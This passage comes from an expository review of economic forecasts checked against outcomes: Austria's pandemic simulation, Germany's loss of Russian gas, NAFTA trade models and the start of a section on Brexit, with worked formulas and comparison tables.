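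Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, uses much simpler data. The model takes a single input-output table with 64 industries and creates about 2,000 simulated workers, who start firms when they see unmet demand. A firm closes when its wealth falls below zero. Once the simulated economy has settled into the pattern in the table, the model runs for another 12 months, and the economy's growth over those months is the forecast for the next year.

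The model's forecasts of Austrian growth for 2011 to 2019 missed by an average of 1.22 percentage points. In the five years that Jaraiz classes as normal, the average error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.54 for a constant forecast of 2% growth. This small advantage depends on leaving out the four years of crisis and weak growth, when the model's forecasts were about two points too high.

The pandemic simulation used more than the "tables alone" of the title. An input-output table for 2019 contains no lockdown, so Jaraiz entered one by hand, month by month, from March 2020 to September 2021. In the first lockdown, hotels and restaurants could use only 2–5% of their workers, and manufacturers 70–95%. The scenario also includes trade disruptions and Austria's wage subsidies, which covered 70% of eligible firms at first and 3% by the end. Labor supply alone has 1,216 settings, one for each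 of 64 industries in each of 19 months, though many leave the industry at its normal level.

| Austria | Simulation | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest quarterly fall in GDP | about −12% | about −15% |
| GDP growth, first year | −4.6% | −6.6% |
| GDP growth, second year | +13.5% | +4.6% |
| GDP growth, third year | +2.6% | +4.7% |
| Peak unemployment | 9.3% | 12.8% |

The simulated fall in the first year is about 70% of the recorded one when growth rates are compared directly. The model's forecasts for ordinary years average about 2.6% growth. If Austria would have grown at that rate without the pandemic, the simulated loss was about 7.2 percentage points and the real loss 9.2, which brings the share closer to 80%.

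Jaraiz suggests that the missing loss may come from people who saved more or stayed at home without being told to. Britain's experience makes this plausible, because the Austrian shocks, like S1 for the UK, follow official restrictions and produced too mild a recession.

The model erred in the opposite direction on the recovery, which it overestimated. Two years after the start, simulated GDP was about 7% above its earlier level, while Austria's actual GDP was still about 1% below. In the model, new firms quickly enter markets with unmet demand, and nothing represents the lasting shortages and caution that slowed the real recovery.

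This is a retrodiction, since Jaraiz knew the course of the pandemic and the size of the recession when setting up the simulation. It can show that a chain of causes could produce a loss of roughly the right size, but not that anyone would have entered the same 1,216 settings in March 2020, when nobody knew there would be a second lockdown in the autumn. A close match also doesn't show that the causes were the right ones, since the reruns of the UK model came near the recorded total in several incompatible ways.

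A failed retrodiction can be more informative. The Austrian simulation used the actual timetable of restrictions and still produced a recovery nearly three times too strong, so the error must come from the model or the strength of the shocks, not from a wrong guess about when the lockdowns would end. The overshoot also suggests that Jaraiz did not adjust the settings until the results matched, which makes the better result for the first year somewhat easier to trust.

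## Predicting an energy cut-off: Germany without Russian gas

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists predicted that Germany would lose between 0.5% and 3% of GDP in the short run if its supply of Russian energy stopped. They had written their paper, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), in ten days. Many people in Germany thought the estimate was far too low. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked in an interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that he said did not work in practice.

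The paper's prediction was conditional and covered both a German embargo and a Russian refusal to sell. Russia sharply reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them on 31 August, so economists could later compare the prediction with what happened. The case adds to the evidence from 2020 because the shortage was different. People could still go to work, but factories and about half of all homes had to replace a fuel or use less of it.

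### From pre-war statistics to a 30% shortfall

Gas made up 27% of the energy Germany used in 2021. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas in 2020, the latest year with full figures. Bachmann and colleagues expected other countries to replace Russian oil and coal without much trouble. Gas was harder to replace because it came mostly by pipeline, and Europe had limited capacity to receive liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. They assumed that new suppliers could provide only 5% of German gas consumption within a year, leaving a gap of 50%. Power stations could cut their gas use by almost 20% of German consumption by burning coal instead. Industry, households and services would have to cover the remaining 30% by using less gas.

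Gas made up only about 1% of Germany's total spending. To judge how easily users could do without it, Bachmann and colleagues took elasticities from earlier research. One review of several hundred estimates found that when the price of gas rose by 1%, users cut their consumption by an average of 0.18% within a year. If nothing else changes, 0.18 is also the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs. The economists used 0.1 to be cautious, and warned that the true value was hard to know for a change this large.

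### A world model and a one-line formula

Many Germans feared that a gas shortage would spread down the supply chain, halting production of glass, then bottles, then medicine. To test this, the economists used a model by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that covers 40 countries and a group for the rest of the world, with 30 industries in each. Input-output tables link the industries, and buyers can replace a scarce German product with a foreign one.

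In the simulation, the European Union blocks all imports from Russia, while workers and machines stay in their old industries. Germany's gross national expenditure (GNE), the total its households, businesses and government spend on consumption and investment, falls by 0.19%. When the economists lower the two most important elasticities to 0.05, the loss rises only to 0.26%. In the journal version of *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024) say this result is probably an underestimate. One possible reason is that the model's data combine gas with electricity and water, so losing Russian gas looks like a small loss within a large industry.

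Their simpler model treats Germany as one producer that combines gas with everything else:

output = (α × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − α)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Output and g, the amount of gas, are shares of their normal levels. α is gas's normal share of costs, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Labor and other inputs stay the same.

In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) look back at the debate and work through a 20% gas cut with α at 1%. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.05, the exponent on g is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69.4. The bracket is then 0.01 × 69.4 + 0.99, or 1.684. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7%. If σ is zero, the Leontief case, output falls by the full 20%.

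The next table also gives results for the 30% cut that the economists assumed in March 2022. It shows the share of Germany's spending that would go to gas if the price rose to match the shortage.

| Elasticity | Output loss, 20% cut | Gas share of spending, 20% cut | Output loss, 30% cut | Gas share of spending, 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 41% | 11% | 90% |
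| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |

Moll and colleagues use the first column to argue that even a little substitution removes most of the damage. The argument is much weaker for a 30% cut, because an elasticity of 0.05 then gives a loss of 11%, close to the most alarming estimates in the German debate. The highest figure from the March models, 2.3% of GNE or 2.2% of GDP, therefore depends on choosing an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and no study of ordinary price changes could settle that choice with much confidence.

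Bachmann and colleagues had another argument against very low elasticities. If an economy can hardly do without gas, the price must soar when gas is scarce, and gas must take up a far larger share of spending. They showed that in their large model, as well as the small one, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ (s + ½ × Δs) × |ln m|

where s is the normal share of gas imports in GNE, Δs is the change in that share, and m is the remaining fraction of gas imports. If imports fall by 30%, |ln m| is 0.357. If the share of gas quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss is (1.2% + 1.8%) × 0.357, or about 1%. Anyone who predicts a much larger loss has to explain why a country would spend a fifth of its money on gas. By that standard, the economists' own 2.3% case was already extreme, since it implies a gas share of 20%. The share in fact rose to around 4% at its peak.

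### Where the 3% came from

The published range is wider than the range of model results because the economists set its upper limit, 3%, by judgment. In an appendix to the March paper, they doubled a 1.5% loss from a severe cut in all fossil fuels, in case supply chains made matters worse than the formula implied. According to the later accounts, they instead rounded 2.3% up to 3% as a safety margin for effects the models left out, such as falling consumer demand.

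The lower limit changed too. Moll and colleagues describe the prediction as a loss of 1% to 3%, while the March 2022 paper gives 0.5% to 3%. A fair test has to use the earlier range, which is wider and therefore easier to satisfy.

### Estimates of 6% to 12%

Other studies predicted much larger losses. The IMK, a union-funded think tank, estimated 6%. Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, published estimates of 8% and 12% in a study paid for by the German trade union federation. The consulting firm Prognos estimated 12.7% in a study for a business association. Michael Hüther, the head of an industry-funded think tank, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed.

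Moll and colleagues argue that these groups had an interest in high estimates because their members relied on cheap Russian gas. They point out that most academic economists surveyed that spring expected a loss of no more than 5%. Funding can't explain the whole disagreement, though, since the German central bank predicted a loss of 5.1%.

The studies also made different assumptions about how much gas manufacturers could save without producing less. The central bank and a group of leading research institutes assumed 10%, as Krebs (2023) explains in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*. Krebs's 2022 study assumed 20%. Any further cut would reduce output. In the institutes' harshest simulation, manufacturers had to cut their gas use by about two-thirds for one quarter, and GDP fell by 10%. Several of these figures describe the worst quarter or a single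 date, so they look larger than a loss averaged over a year.

A two-thirds cut for factories was possible because German emergency plans gave households priority. Industry and services used about half of the country's gas, so if households had saved nothing, a shortfall of 30% of all gas would have cut those businesses' supply by around 60%. The March appendix assumes that households do not save gas and that firms bear the whole shock, yet it still puts their cut at 30%. For a cut of 60%, the formula gives a loss far above 3%. Whether households would turn down their heating was therefore a central question, but it received less attention than the chemistry of BASF's plants.

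### What happened

From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of 2019 to 2021. Industry used 26% less, and households and small businesses used 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals fell by close to 20%, while it fell only slightly in the rest of industry.

GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures have changed slightly since the first estimates. *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary by Brookings, whose journal published the retrospective, gives falls of 0.5% and 0.1% for the two winter quarters, while the data of late October 2023 show falls of 0.4% and 0.03%. Unemployment rose by about 350,000 people between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2023, far less than Hüther had feared.

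The outcome clearly contradicts the idea that gas had no substitutes at all. With an elasticity of zero throughout industry, a 26% fall in its gas use would have reduced industrial production by 26%. It contradicts the estimates of 6% to 12% less directly, because those described a severe gas shortage, which never came. But the scenario in *What if?* didn't come about either:

| Share of normal gas consumption | Scenario of March 2022 | July 2022 to March 2023 |
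|---|---|---|
| Lost Russian gas | 55% | 41% |
| Extra gas from other countries | 5% | 33% |
| Savings in power stations | almost 20% | under 1% |
| Savings by industry, households and services | 30% | about 20% |
| Extra gas put into storage | none | 10% |

The economists greatly underestimated how much gas Germany could buy elsewhere. Norway supplied almost half of the extra gas, and much of the rest arrived as LNG through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals. They also greatly overestimated how much gas power stations would save, which partly offset the first error. French nuclear reactors were out of service for maintenance and a drought reduced hydroelectric power, so Europe needed its gas-fired plants.

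The same group made a more precise forecast in early August 2022, when deliveries had already fallen. It expected gas savings of 26% in industry, 16% in households and 45% in power stations. The figures for industry and households were almost exactly right, but power stations saved 2%.

Neighboring countries also absorbed much of the cut in Russian gas. At the conference where Moll and colleagues presented their paper, James Hamilton, an economist known for research on oil shocks, showed that Germany had been passing gas on to France, Belgium and Switzerland, and that these exports fell when Russian deliveries stopped (*Discussion of "The Power of Substitution"*, 2023). As a result, Germany's net imports fell only from about 8 to 6 billion cubic meters a month.

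### How much GDP did Germany lose?

GDP growth does not prove that the loss was small, because forecasters had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. The prediction was about how far GDP would fall below the level it would have reached with Russian gas. Krebs and *What if?* both used a joint forecast that five research institutes published in spring 2022 as a stand-in for that level.

Krebs calculates a loss of 4.3% for the year to the first quarter of 2023, which is larger than the loss he calculates for the pandemic year of 2020 by the same method. In the 2024 version of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues calculate that GDP averaged 1.9% below forecast between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and that the gap reached 3% after a year.

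Part of the difference comes from what each number measures. Krebs describes the 4.3% in one place as the gap after a year and in another as the sum of four quarterly gaps. The first description fits better, because the same method gives only 2.5% for 2020, although German GDP fell by 4.5% that year. Much of the lost output had returned by the end of 2020, whereas the gap kept growing during the energy crisis, so an end-of-year figure makes the energy crisis look worse relative to 2020. If the gap grew by equal steps to 4.3%, it averaged about 2.7% over the four quarters. Both estimates of the average are then inside the predicted range.

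The two sides also disagree about what the baseline should leave out. Krebs wants to measure the cost of the whole energy crisis, and notes that the spring forecast already allowed for some of the damage from high energy prices. In December 2021, the central bank had expected GDP to grow by more than 5% over the same four quarters, so 4.3% is probably too low for measuring the whole cost. But *What if?* predicted only the effect of a stop in deliveries, and warned that rising energy prices might cost Germany more in addition. The spring forecast is a better baseline for that narrower question.

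Any other harm to the economy after spring 2022 would make the loss from the gas cut look too large. The European Central Bank began to raise interest rates in July. Krebs replies that the bank did so largely because of energy prices, and that supply bottlenecks were easing and trade with China was growing. Bachmann and colleagues consider 1.9% an upper bound, since it includes the damage from everything else that went wrong.

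The original estimate of a 2.2% loss may have been close to the outcome because an overly severe scenario offset damage that the model left out. The March scenario assumed 30% less gas for users other than power stations, but industry and households actually used about 22% less. With that smaller cut and the same elasticity of 0.1, the simple formula gives a loss of 0.9%, about half of the 1.9% gap. The baseline is too uncertain to confirm this explanation.

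The range from 0.5% to 3% is also wide, so a loss inside it supports the model only moderately. The range did usefully exclude a loss of 6% or more, and no plausible baseline implies a loss that large.

### Substitution or lost production?

Moll and colleagues attribute the mild outcome to substitution. Krebs says there is little basis for this, citing the research institutes' finding that two-thirds of industry's gas savings in 2022 came from producing less and only a third from greater efficiency or switching to other fuels.

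This is partly a disagreement about what counts as substitution. BASF cut its production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, and imported ammonia from places with cheaper gas, including from its own plant in the United States. This appears as lost production in statistics for the German chemical industry, but it is substitution for a German factory that needs ammonia, because the factory can keep running. One study found that 300 products account for about 90% of industrial gas use in Germany, and that countries trade these products heavily.

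The imports protected the chemical plants' customers, but the plants' own output still fell. Energy-intensive industries make up 16.4% of industrial production, and manufacturing makes up about a quarter of the German economy, so a 20% fall in energy-intensive output alone would reduce GDP by roughly 0.8%. This is a real loss, and it fits the prediction well. Industry leaders had described a chain reaction in which the makers of cars, machines and medicines would suffer similar losses, but those manufacturers did not see such losses.

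Moll and colleagues say that future studies should spend less effort on such chain reactions. That may be too strong a lesson to draw from one case. German firms could buy the missing products abroad because gas was much cheaper outside Europe. In early 2020, by contrast, factories in many countries closed within weeks of each other, and the loss of foreign supplies was one cause of shortages.

### Idle workers and lower wages

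Hamilton's main objection is that the formula holds the amount of labor and capital fixed. Layoffs and idle machines define a recession, so the calculation rules out the usual kind of recession by assumption. After several oil shocks, for example, Americans stopped buying cars that used a lot of fuel, and the job losses in car plants made the downturn worse.

Moll and colleagues accept that this is probably the biggest gap in their analysis. They had written in the March paper that losses would stay below 3% if governments and central banks supported demand. Two later studies simulated the same gas cut but included falling consumer demand. One found a loss of just under 3%, and the other found up to 3.4%.

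Hamilton also explains why this channel mattered less in 2022. People can turn down a thermostat without changing anything else they buy, whereas expensive gasoline affects which car they buy and whether they buy one at all. If Hamilton is right, omitting this channel mattered little for the gas prediction but would matter more for one about oil. Oil's share of spending is also about twice that of gas. Raising α from 1% to 2% increases the formula's loss for a 20% cut, at an elasticity of 0.05, from 2.7% to about 4.5%.

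Krebs argues that GDP was the wrong measure in any case. Real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. Over the first year of the crisis they were 3.4% below forecasts, compared with 0.8% in the pandemic and 0.4% in the financial crisis. GDP measures production, so it does not show that Germans had to trade more of their output for foreign energy. The cost of net energy imports rose from 70 billion to 137 billion euros, an extra 2% of national income.

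The fall in real wages is a strong argument against calling the energy crisis mild, but a weaker one against the prediction. Bachmann and colleagues used GNE alongside GDP because it reflects the higher cost of imports, but they did not forecast wages. Gas prices had also climbed well before the invasion, from under 20 euros per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to almost 150 that December, so some of the fall would have happened even if Russia had kept delivering gas in 2022. Still, a government that read only the GDP forecast would have been badly prepared for what most workers experienced.

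### Weather, subsidies and price signals

Warm weather explains only part of the fall in Germany's gas use, although some commentators credited the mild outcome to a warm winter. Energy economists measure the need for heating in degree days, which add up how far each day's temperature falls below a comfortable level. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, against about 2,850 on the long-term trend. Moll and colleagues estimate that the difference saved 18 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas, less than 13% of the total saving that year. The research institutes attribute more to the weather, 6 of the 17 percentage points by which gas use fell, because they compare 2022 with 2021, which was unusually cold.

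Government support mattered more, and its form suited the model. The German scheme paid each household the part of the market price above 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of its past gas use, regardless of how much it currently used. Suppose a household normally uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours and the price rises from 5 to 25 cents. Its bill would rise from 500 to 2,500 euros. The scheme pays 8,000 × 13 cents, or 1,040 euros, which leaves 1,460. If the household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours less, it still saves the full 250 euros. With a simple price cap of 12 cents, it would save only 120.

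Tarek Hassan, the other invited commentator at the conference, thought the prediction had proved right but considered this kind of policy essential. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that a production function assumes that people feel the higher price and respond to it, and many governments prevent this. The March paper had recommended payments that would preserve the incentive to save gas. Its prediction was therefore partly about how sensibly the government would act, which no one could infer from the elasticities. Many households also began to save gas in the first weeks of the war, before their bills rose.

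### Would a cut-off in April have cost more?

The debate in March 2022 was about stopping deliveries immediately, but the complete stop came five months later, after Germany had refilled much of its gas storage. Moll and colleagues estimated the effect of an earlier stop. Germany took in about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August 2022, equivalent to roughly 40% of its storage capacity. At the end of the winter, its storage was 65% full. Without that gas, and with everything else unchanged, it would have been 25% full.

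Monthly figures lead to the same conclusion for the rest of the year, because demand is low in summer and storage would never have run empty. The authors add that people would have saved more gas if supplies had been tighter. They acknowledge that prices would probably have risen earlier or further, at a higher economic cost. Krebs expects that the price would have risen above 300 euros per megawatt-hour and stayed there until winter.

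Both sides were evaluating their own work. Moll and Schularick had co-written *What if?*, and Krebs had written one of the studies with the highest estimates. The storage calculation is simple enough for anyone to check, and it makes a physical shortage after an April embargo look unlikely. It does not show how much GDP would have fallen, which was the figure in dispute.

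## Predicting changes in trade barriers: NAFTA, Brexit and tariffs

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and removed nearly all tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Governments relied on economists' models to predict its effects. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) found that three of the most prominent models had drastically underestimated the growth of North American trade and largely failed to predict which industries would change most. NAFTA's effects should have been easier to predict than those of a lockdown or a gas cut-off, because a trade agreement sets out in advance which tariffs will fall and by how much, giving economists time to prepare.

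### From a tariff to a forecast

An applied general equilibrium model contains several countries that trade with each other. Each country's industries buy from one another as in its input-output table, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) describes how economists use such a model to study a trade agreement.

The economist picks a base year before the agreement and calibrates the model by choosing parameters that make it reproduce that year's data. The input-output table shows the shares of each industry's spending that go to labor, capital and materials, and these shares become the parameters of its production function. The tariffs come from published rates or tariff revenues. The economist then sets the tariffs to their new values, solves the model again and compares the result with the base year. The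 economist changes no other inputs, so the difference is the predicted effect of the tariffs.

The model also needs a rule for how buyers choose between imported and domestic goods. Most of the NAFTA models used the Armington assumption, under which a German car and a Japanese car are different products that only partly replace each other. In a simple form, the rule is

imports / domestic sales = k × (domestic price / import price)^σ

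Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between imported and domestic goods, usually taken from earlier research. The constant k comes from the base year. Suppose a country buys $90 million of domestic shoes and $10 million of imported ones, and charges a 20% tariff. If both kinds cost the same before the tariff and σ is 3, then k must be (10/90) × 1.2³, or 0.192, to reproduce those sales. Removing the tariff makes the two prices equal, so the ratio of imports to domestic sales rises to 0.192. If domestic sales stay at $90 million, imports rise by 73%, to $17.3 million. If σ were 8, they would rise by 330%.

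The constant k covers every reason for low imports other than the tariff, such as unfamiliar brands or customs paperwork. The model treats all of these as a lasting preference for domestic goods. If the agreement also makes the paperwork easier, the model's prediction will leave out the extra trade unless the economist enters that change separately.

### Too little trade, in the wrong industries

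A model by Brown, Deardorff and Stern predicted that NAFTA would raise Mexico's exports by 50.8%, but they rose by 140.6% between 1988 and 1999. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) checked a model by the economist Horacio Sobarzo against changes in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to Mexico's GDP, from 1989 to 2009. The model predicted that imports would fall in nine of 21 industries, but they fell only in petroleum.

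The correlation between predicted and actual growth, with larger industries counting for more, was −0.12. Kehoe also fitted a line of the form

actual growth = a + b × predicted growth

Perfect predictions would give an a of 0 and a b of 1. Sobarzo's predictions gave an a of 104 and a b of −0.77. So actual growth was about 100 percentage points higher than predicted on average, and it was slightly lower in industries where the model had predicted more growth.

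Dixon and Rimmer (2009), in *Forecasting with a CGE model*, object that this kind of test counts the effects of other changes on trade as errors in the models. The models predicted the effect of NAFTA with other things unchanged, whereas the recorded figures also include the effects of new technology, changing tastes and world prices over a decade or more. The gap between 50.8% and 140.6% therefore does not show by itself that Brown, Deardorff and Stern underestimated NAFTA's effect.

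The objection is weaker against the industry results. If trade had grown for reasons that affected all industries equally, the correlation would not have changed. To explain the result, other events would have had to favor the industries in which NAFTA mattered least. Kehoe and colleagues also report that adding the actual changes in tariffs with the rest of the world made the NAFTA models only slightly more accurate.

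The predictions that mattered most to voters are the hardest to test. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* reports that four modeling teams predicted NAFTA would raise economic welfare by 2% to 5% of GDP in Mexico, about 0.1% in the United States and not at all in Canada. The predicted U.S. gain is too small to distinguish from a small error in the baseline.

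### Goods that hardly crossed the border

Kehoe's conference summary, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, attributes the models' errors to inferring what each country was good at making from what it already exported. But after a trade agreement, trade tends to grow fastest in goods that the countries had traded very little or not at all.

In an invented example, Mexico imports $90 million of pumps and $10 million of valves, and charges a 20% tariff on each. If the elasticity is 3 and domestic sales don't change, the model predicts that removing the tariff will raise imports of each by 73%. But exporters could already be selling pumps to most of the Mexican firms that want them, while the end of the tariff could lead valve makers to open their first Mexican sales offices.

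| | Before | Model's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | $90 million | $156 million | $135 million |
| Valves | $10 million | $17 million | $50 million |
| Total | $100 million | $173 million | $185 million |

The predicted total is fairly close, but the model predicts that 90% of the growth will be in pumps, when almost half of it is in valves. A higher elasticity would not correct this, because it would raise both predictions by the same proportion. If Mexico had imported no valves, k would be zero and the model would predict no valve imports at any elasticity.

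Kehoe, Jack Rossbach and Kim Ruhl turned this observation into a simple rule. They sorted 1,836 products by how much two countries traded them in 1989–1991, then counted up from the least traded until the products made up 10% of the trade in 1989. For Canada's exports to Mexico, this took 1,326 products, while the six most traded products made up about the same share. They predicted that trade would grow fastest in the industries with the largest share of these least traded products.

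The next table compares the rule with Sobarzo's model for some of Mexico's imports.

| Industry | Actual growth | Sobarzo's model | Little-traded products rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 576% | −12% | 341% |
| Chemicals | 219% | −3% | 116% |
| Food | 129% | −5% | 95% |
| Metal products | 95% | 10% | 91% |
| Leather | 60% | 0% | 246% |
| Wood | 3% | 12% | 66% |
| Petroleum | −71% | −7% | 68% |

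Across all 21 industries, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. For the six trade flows between pairs of NAFTA countries, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. The predictions are far from precise, but the rule uses no tariffs, elasticities or input-output tables.

The rule's prediction for metal products was close overall but much too low for Canada, whose exports of these products to Mexico rose by about 2,700% rather than the predicted 238%. This error hardly affected the total because the United States supplied 99.7% of the original trade. Changes also varied widely between individual products. Mexico's imports of wrenches fell slightly while its imports of scissors nearly tripled, though both were little traded.

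Little-traded goods probably explain why the models predicted the wrong pattern across industries better than they explain why the predicted totals were too low. Kehoe and Ruhl found that these goods accounted for only 10% of the growth in trade among the NAFTA countries, compared with 26% of the growth in trade between the United States and Chile, China and Korea. Most of the additional North American trade was therefore in goods whose trade already appeared in the models' base-year data.

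### A better result for Spain

Kehoe's example of a successful model is one of Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986. The main reform replaced a complicated set of indirect taxes with a value-added tax, and changes in trade barriers were less important. The results show how much the model's accuracy depends on what it is used to predict and on what else happens in the same year. In the table, "other shocks" are changes in the economy that did not come from the reform.

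| What the economists put into the model | Correlation with actual changes in consumer prices | Correlation with actual changes in public finances |
|---|---|---|
| The reform alone | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| Other shocks alone | 0.87 | −0.70 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Simulating the reform alone predicted public finances very well. The model predicted that indirect taxes would rise by 3.3% of GDP, compared with an actual rise of 2.4%, and it correctly predicted a fall in tariff revenue. But the comparison covers only five items, and a large rise in one of them makes a high correlation easier to get.

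The reform alone was useless for forecasting consumer prices. With only the reform included, the model predicted that transport would become 2.6% more expensive relative to other goods, but transport became 4.0% cheaper. With the other shocks added, the model gave a fall of 6.2%. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore a retrodiction, which supports the model's account of how prices respond but would not have helped anyone forecast them in 1985. The NAFTA models might also have looked more accurate if economists had added the other shocks of the 1990s, but they would still have predicted no trade in goods that were not traded in the base year.

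### A newer model of NAFTA

In *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, Serge Shikher, an economist at the US International Trade Commission, ran a newer kind of model on 1989 data to see whether it would have done better. In this model, each industry makes many goods, and countries differ in how efficiently they make each one. Buyers choose the cheapest source after trade costs are included. Low imports therefore result from trade costs and productivity, not from a fixed preference for domestic goods.

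Shikher estimated the total cost of trading between each pair of countries from their distance, shared borders, languages and trade agreements. To simulate NAFTA, he subtracted the old tariffs and the estimated cost of non-tariff barriers, such as quotas, from this total. The table shows the simulated changes in each country's total trade relative to its GDP.

| | Actual, 1989–2008 | Brown, Deardorff and Stern | Shikher |
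|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 67% | 4% | 45% |
| Canadian imports | 58% | 4% | 37% |
| Mexican exports | 120% | 51% | 130% |
| Mexican imports | 64% | 34% | 58% |
| US exports | 39% | 3% | 24% |
| US imports | 46% | 2% | 18% |

The newer model's predictions of individual industries' import shares in US trade with Canada and Mexico had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.31 for the older model's. For the much smaller trade between Canada and Mexico, the newer model's correlations were negative.

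In the same conference volume, Kehoe doubted that models of this type, as they then stood, would help more than those of the 1990s, because they work much like Armington models. His view is partly supported by Shikher's reruns, which replaced Shikher's own inputs step by step with those of Brown, Deardorff and Stern.

| Version | Correlation with outcome | Average size of predicted change |
|---|---|---|
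| Shikher's model and inputs | 0.95 | 43% |
| Elasticity reduced from 8.28 to 3 | 0.87 | 10% |
| Elasticity of 3 and the older estimates of barriers | 0.74 | 8% |
| Brown, Deardorff and Stern, same trade flows | 0.44 | 10% |

The actual changes averaged 36%. With an elasticity of 3, the newer model underestimated them about as badly as the old one did, so the higher elasticity explains most of its success in predicting how much trade would grow. Its predictions of which industries would see the most growth improved for other reasons, including better estimates of non-tariff barriers. Those estimates come from a database published in 2007, so they were not available in 1992.

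Dixon and Rimmer's objection also applies to successful predictions. Shikher's model predicted that NAFTA would increase trade among its three members by 62.2% relative to their combined GDP, and the actual increase from 1989 to 2008 was 66.5%. If a substantial part of that increase had other causes, the model overestimated NAFTA's effect, even though its prediction was close to the recorded change.

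### Five hundred commodities

Economists need a baseline for each industry to separate a tariff's effect from everything else. Dixon and Rimmer tested how well a large model of the US economy could provide one. They used only information available by 1998 to forecast the output of 503 commodities in 2005, then compared the forecasts with actual output. This was a retrodiction, since they did it in 2009, but using only old data left them less room for hindsight.

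Dixon and Rimmer first ran the model on 1992–1998 and solved for the changes in technology and tastes that would explain what had happened. If people bought more of a good than its price and their incomes implied, for example, the excess counted as a shift in tastes toward that good. They assumed that most of these trends would continue, and added forecasts of GDP, investment, energy use and other totals that US government agencies had published by 1998.

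The model's forecasts differed from actual output by an average of 18.9% of actual output. That is a large error for a period in which GDP grew by 21.6%. However, output fell by 66% for slippers and rose by 218% for computer peripherals, so forecasting average growth for every commodity would also have produced large errors. Dixon and Rimmer compared the model with a forecast that each commodity would keep growing at its 1992–1998 rate. The model's average error was 42% smaller, which implies an error of about 33% for the trend forecast.

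For railroad equipment, the model predicted output better than extending the past trend did. Output had grown fast because railroads were investing heavily, and extending the trend gave a further rise of 90% by 2005. In the model, railroads entered 1998 with plenty of equipment and low returns, so they stopped buying more. The model predicted a rise of 1.5%, but output fell by 9.3%.

The model's worst forecast was for asbestos products. US output had fallen while imports grew and exports almost disappeared, which seemed to leave more asbestos for American manufacturers. The model accounted for this with a rise in the amount of asbestos that vehicle and aircraft makers used per unit, and Dixon and Rimmer extended that trend. They forecast a 51% rise, but the outcome was a 40% fall. They admit that almost anyone could have foreseen in 1998 that manufacturers would use less asbestos.

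Dixon and Rimmer then replaced their assumptions with the actual figures, one group at a time, to find out where the errors came from.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Only what was available by 1998 | 18.9% |
| Plus actual economic totals and energy figures | 17.7% |
| Plus actual shifts in trade | 11.6% |
| Plus actual changes in technology and tastes | 4.6% |
| Plus everything else | 0% |

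The zero in the last row is true by construction, because a model with all its inputs set to their actual values must reproduce the outcome. The more useful finding is that shifts in trade mattered a lot, even though most of the commodities had import and export shares below 15%. Growth in a commodity's exports from 1992 to 1998 explained only 3% of the variation in export growth over the next seven years, and the figure for imports was 7%. Butter imports varied between almost nothing and about $130 million a year. Forecasters are therefore likely to be badly wrong if they attribute all later growth in an industry's trade to a tariff, or if they assume that trade would otherwise have followed its old trend.

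### Brexit and the 4% forecast

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union. Around that time, academic and professional economists forecast that leaving would reduce GDP in the long run, by about 4% on average. They typically assumed that leaving would raise trade barriers, and that less trade would make the economy less productive.

Forecasting Brexit required more guesswork than forecasting NAFTA. Under the agreement that Britain and the EU reached in December 2020, goods still cross the border without tariffs or quotas. The new barriers are customs checks, separate regulations and other costs that don't appear in tariff schedules. Some forecasters estimated these costs by statistically comparing how much countries trade inside and outside a trade bloc.

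In *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) estimated that Brexit had reduced UK GDP by 4% to 6% by 2021 and by 6% to 8% by 2025. On these estimates, the average forecast of the loss was about right after five years and too small after nine. The two ends of each range come from different methods, so the ranges do not cover all the uncertainty.

### Measuring a Britain that stayed

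The first method compares Britain with 33 other countries: the 27 remaining EU members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Bloom and colleagues used the weighted average of these countries' growth in GDP per person to estimate how much Britain's would have grown without Brexit. They weighted the countries in five ways, including by size, by trade with Britain and equally.

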